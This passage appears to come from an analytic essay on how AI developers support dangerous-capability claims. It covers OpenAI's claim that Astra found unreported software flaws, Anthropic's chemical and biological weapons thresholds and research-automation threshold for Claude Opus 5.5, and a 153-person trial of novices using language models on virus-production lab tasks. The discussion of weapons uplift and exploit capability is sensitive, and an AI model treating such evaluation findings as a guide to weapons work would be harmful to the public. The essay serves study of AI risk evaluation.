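The final classification is mainly a technique claim, because working attacks were the most persuasive evidence. Two unreported flaws are better evidence than a perfect score on known ones, since a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody has published. OpenAI says Astra has this capability "with the right tools and access", and that the published results come from a restricted form of access, not the ordinary product. The public evidence is weakest in supporting the word "many" in the threshold. The attacks OpenAI describes in detail involve browser software and one operating system, so the claim about many systems depends on generalising from them or on evidence OpenAI hasn't published.

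### One weapons threshold and the next

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities.

The first half of this finding is a precaution. In its published summaries of model tests, Anthropic (2026) says that Opus 5.5 is about as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as meeting CB-1. It says in its discussion of Mythos 5.1, another recent model, that it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model passes this threshold. Anthropic therefore applies the safeguards to Opus 5.5 without having demonstrated that the model can give this help.

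The second half is the claim that the model can't substitute for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. The main evidence is the failures that experts observed when they probed the model. Opus 5.5 struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on abstracts. It also made mistakes that users without expertise in the area didn't notice.

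These failures show that the model fell short when used the way the experts used it. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi objects to similar reasoning about an earlier model. Anthropic had pointed to that model's unproductive checking of its own work and its poor judgement of how much a task required, and thezvi replies that what matters is what a smart user can elicit. The objection is strong for faults that better instructions might correct, such as reading only abstracts, but weaker for a lack of new ideas, because a user who can supply them already has much of the scarce expertise.

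Anthropic's finding on AI research is closer to a measurement. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test made from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, while Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%. "Cannot" here partly means scoring below a cut-off, and anyone who doubts the finding can question the test conditions or the choice of 85%. Anthropic also saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress because of AI, which it counted as further evidence.

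Anthropic infers that two smaller models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, don't reach the higher thresholds because Opus 5.5 doesn't, and they are less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests. The inference depends on the models ranking in the same order on the dangerous task as on these tests. Haiku 5.5's results are a mild reason for doubt, because it beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences. However, it was worse at designing new sequences and at long research tasks, which seem more relevant to making a weapon. Any mistake about Opus 5.5 would also carry over to both smaller models.

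The thresholds can change too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for new weapons and for automated AI research. Two findings that a model is "below the threshold" may therefore refer to different thresholds if one was made before an update and the other after it.

### A trial with 153 novices

A demonstration is enough to show that an AI system exploited a flaw, but a claim about help, like CB-1, needs a comparison with people who didn't have the system, because those who had it might have succeeded anyway. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison, made in a laboratory between June and August 2025.

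Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them all four hours of training in using language models. They randomly assigned 77 to work with the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received no method and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

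Four of the people with language models (5.2%) and five of those without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with anything from a reduction of about a quarter in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

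This result doesn't show that language models couldn't help novices. Far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected, and they calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. There were also signs that the models helped people get further without finishing. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step.

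The trial's result is a measured quantity, with a control group and stated conditions, but it depends on the users, the laboratory and the eight-week period as well as on the models. About 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and people with models requested the right materials about as often as people without them. If the claim is read as being about a usable technique, the four who finished show that a novice with a language model can complete the sequence of tasks. But five others did it without one, so the four successes don't show how much the models helped.

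The result doesn't extend to users with other skills. A trained biologist might notice a wrong sequence that a novice would order, and someone better at prompting might get the right sequence from the model. Heavier use alone may not help, since participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and tested the tasks separately, so the trial doesn't show whether anyone could have managed the whole project alone.

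The interval also does not limit what later models could do. GPT-5 became available to participants only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and all the general-purpose models in the trial are now out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, or what people could do with better tools built around a model. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then developers had released newer models that no comparable trial had tested.
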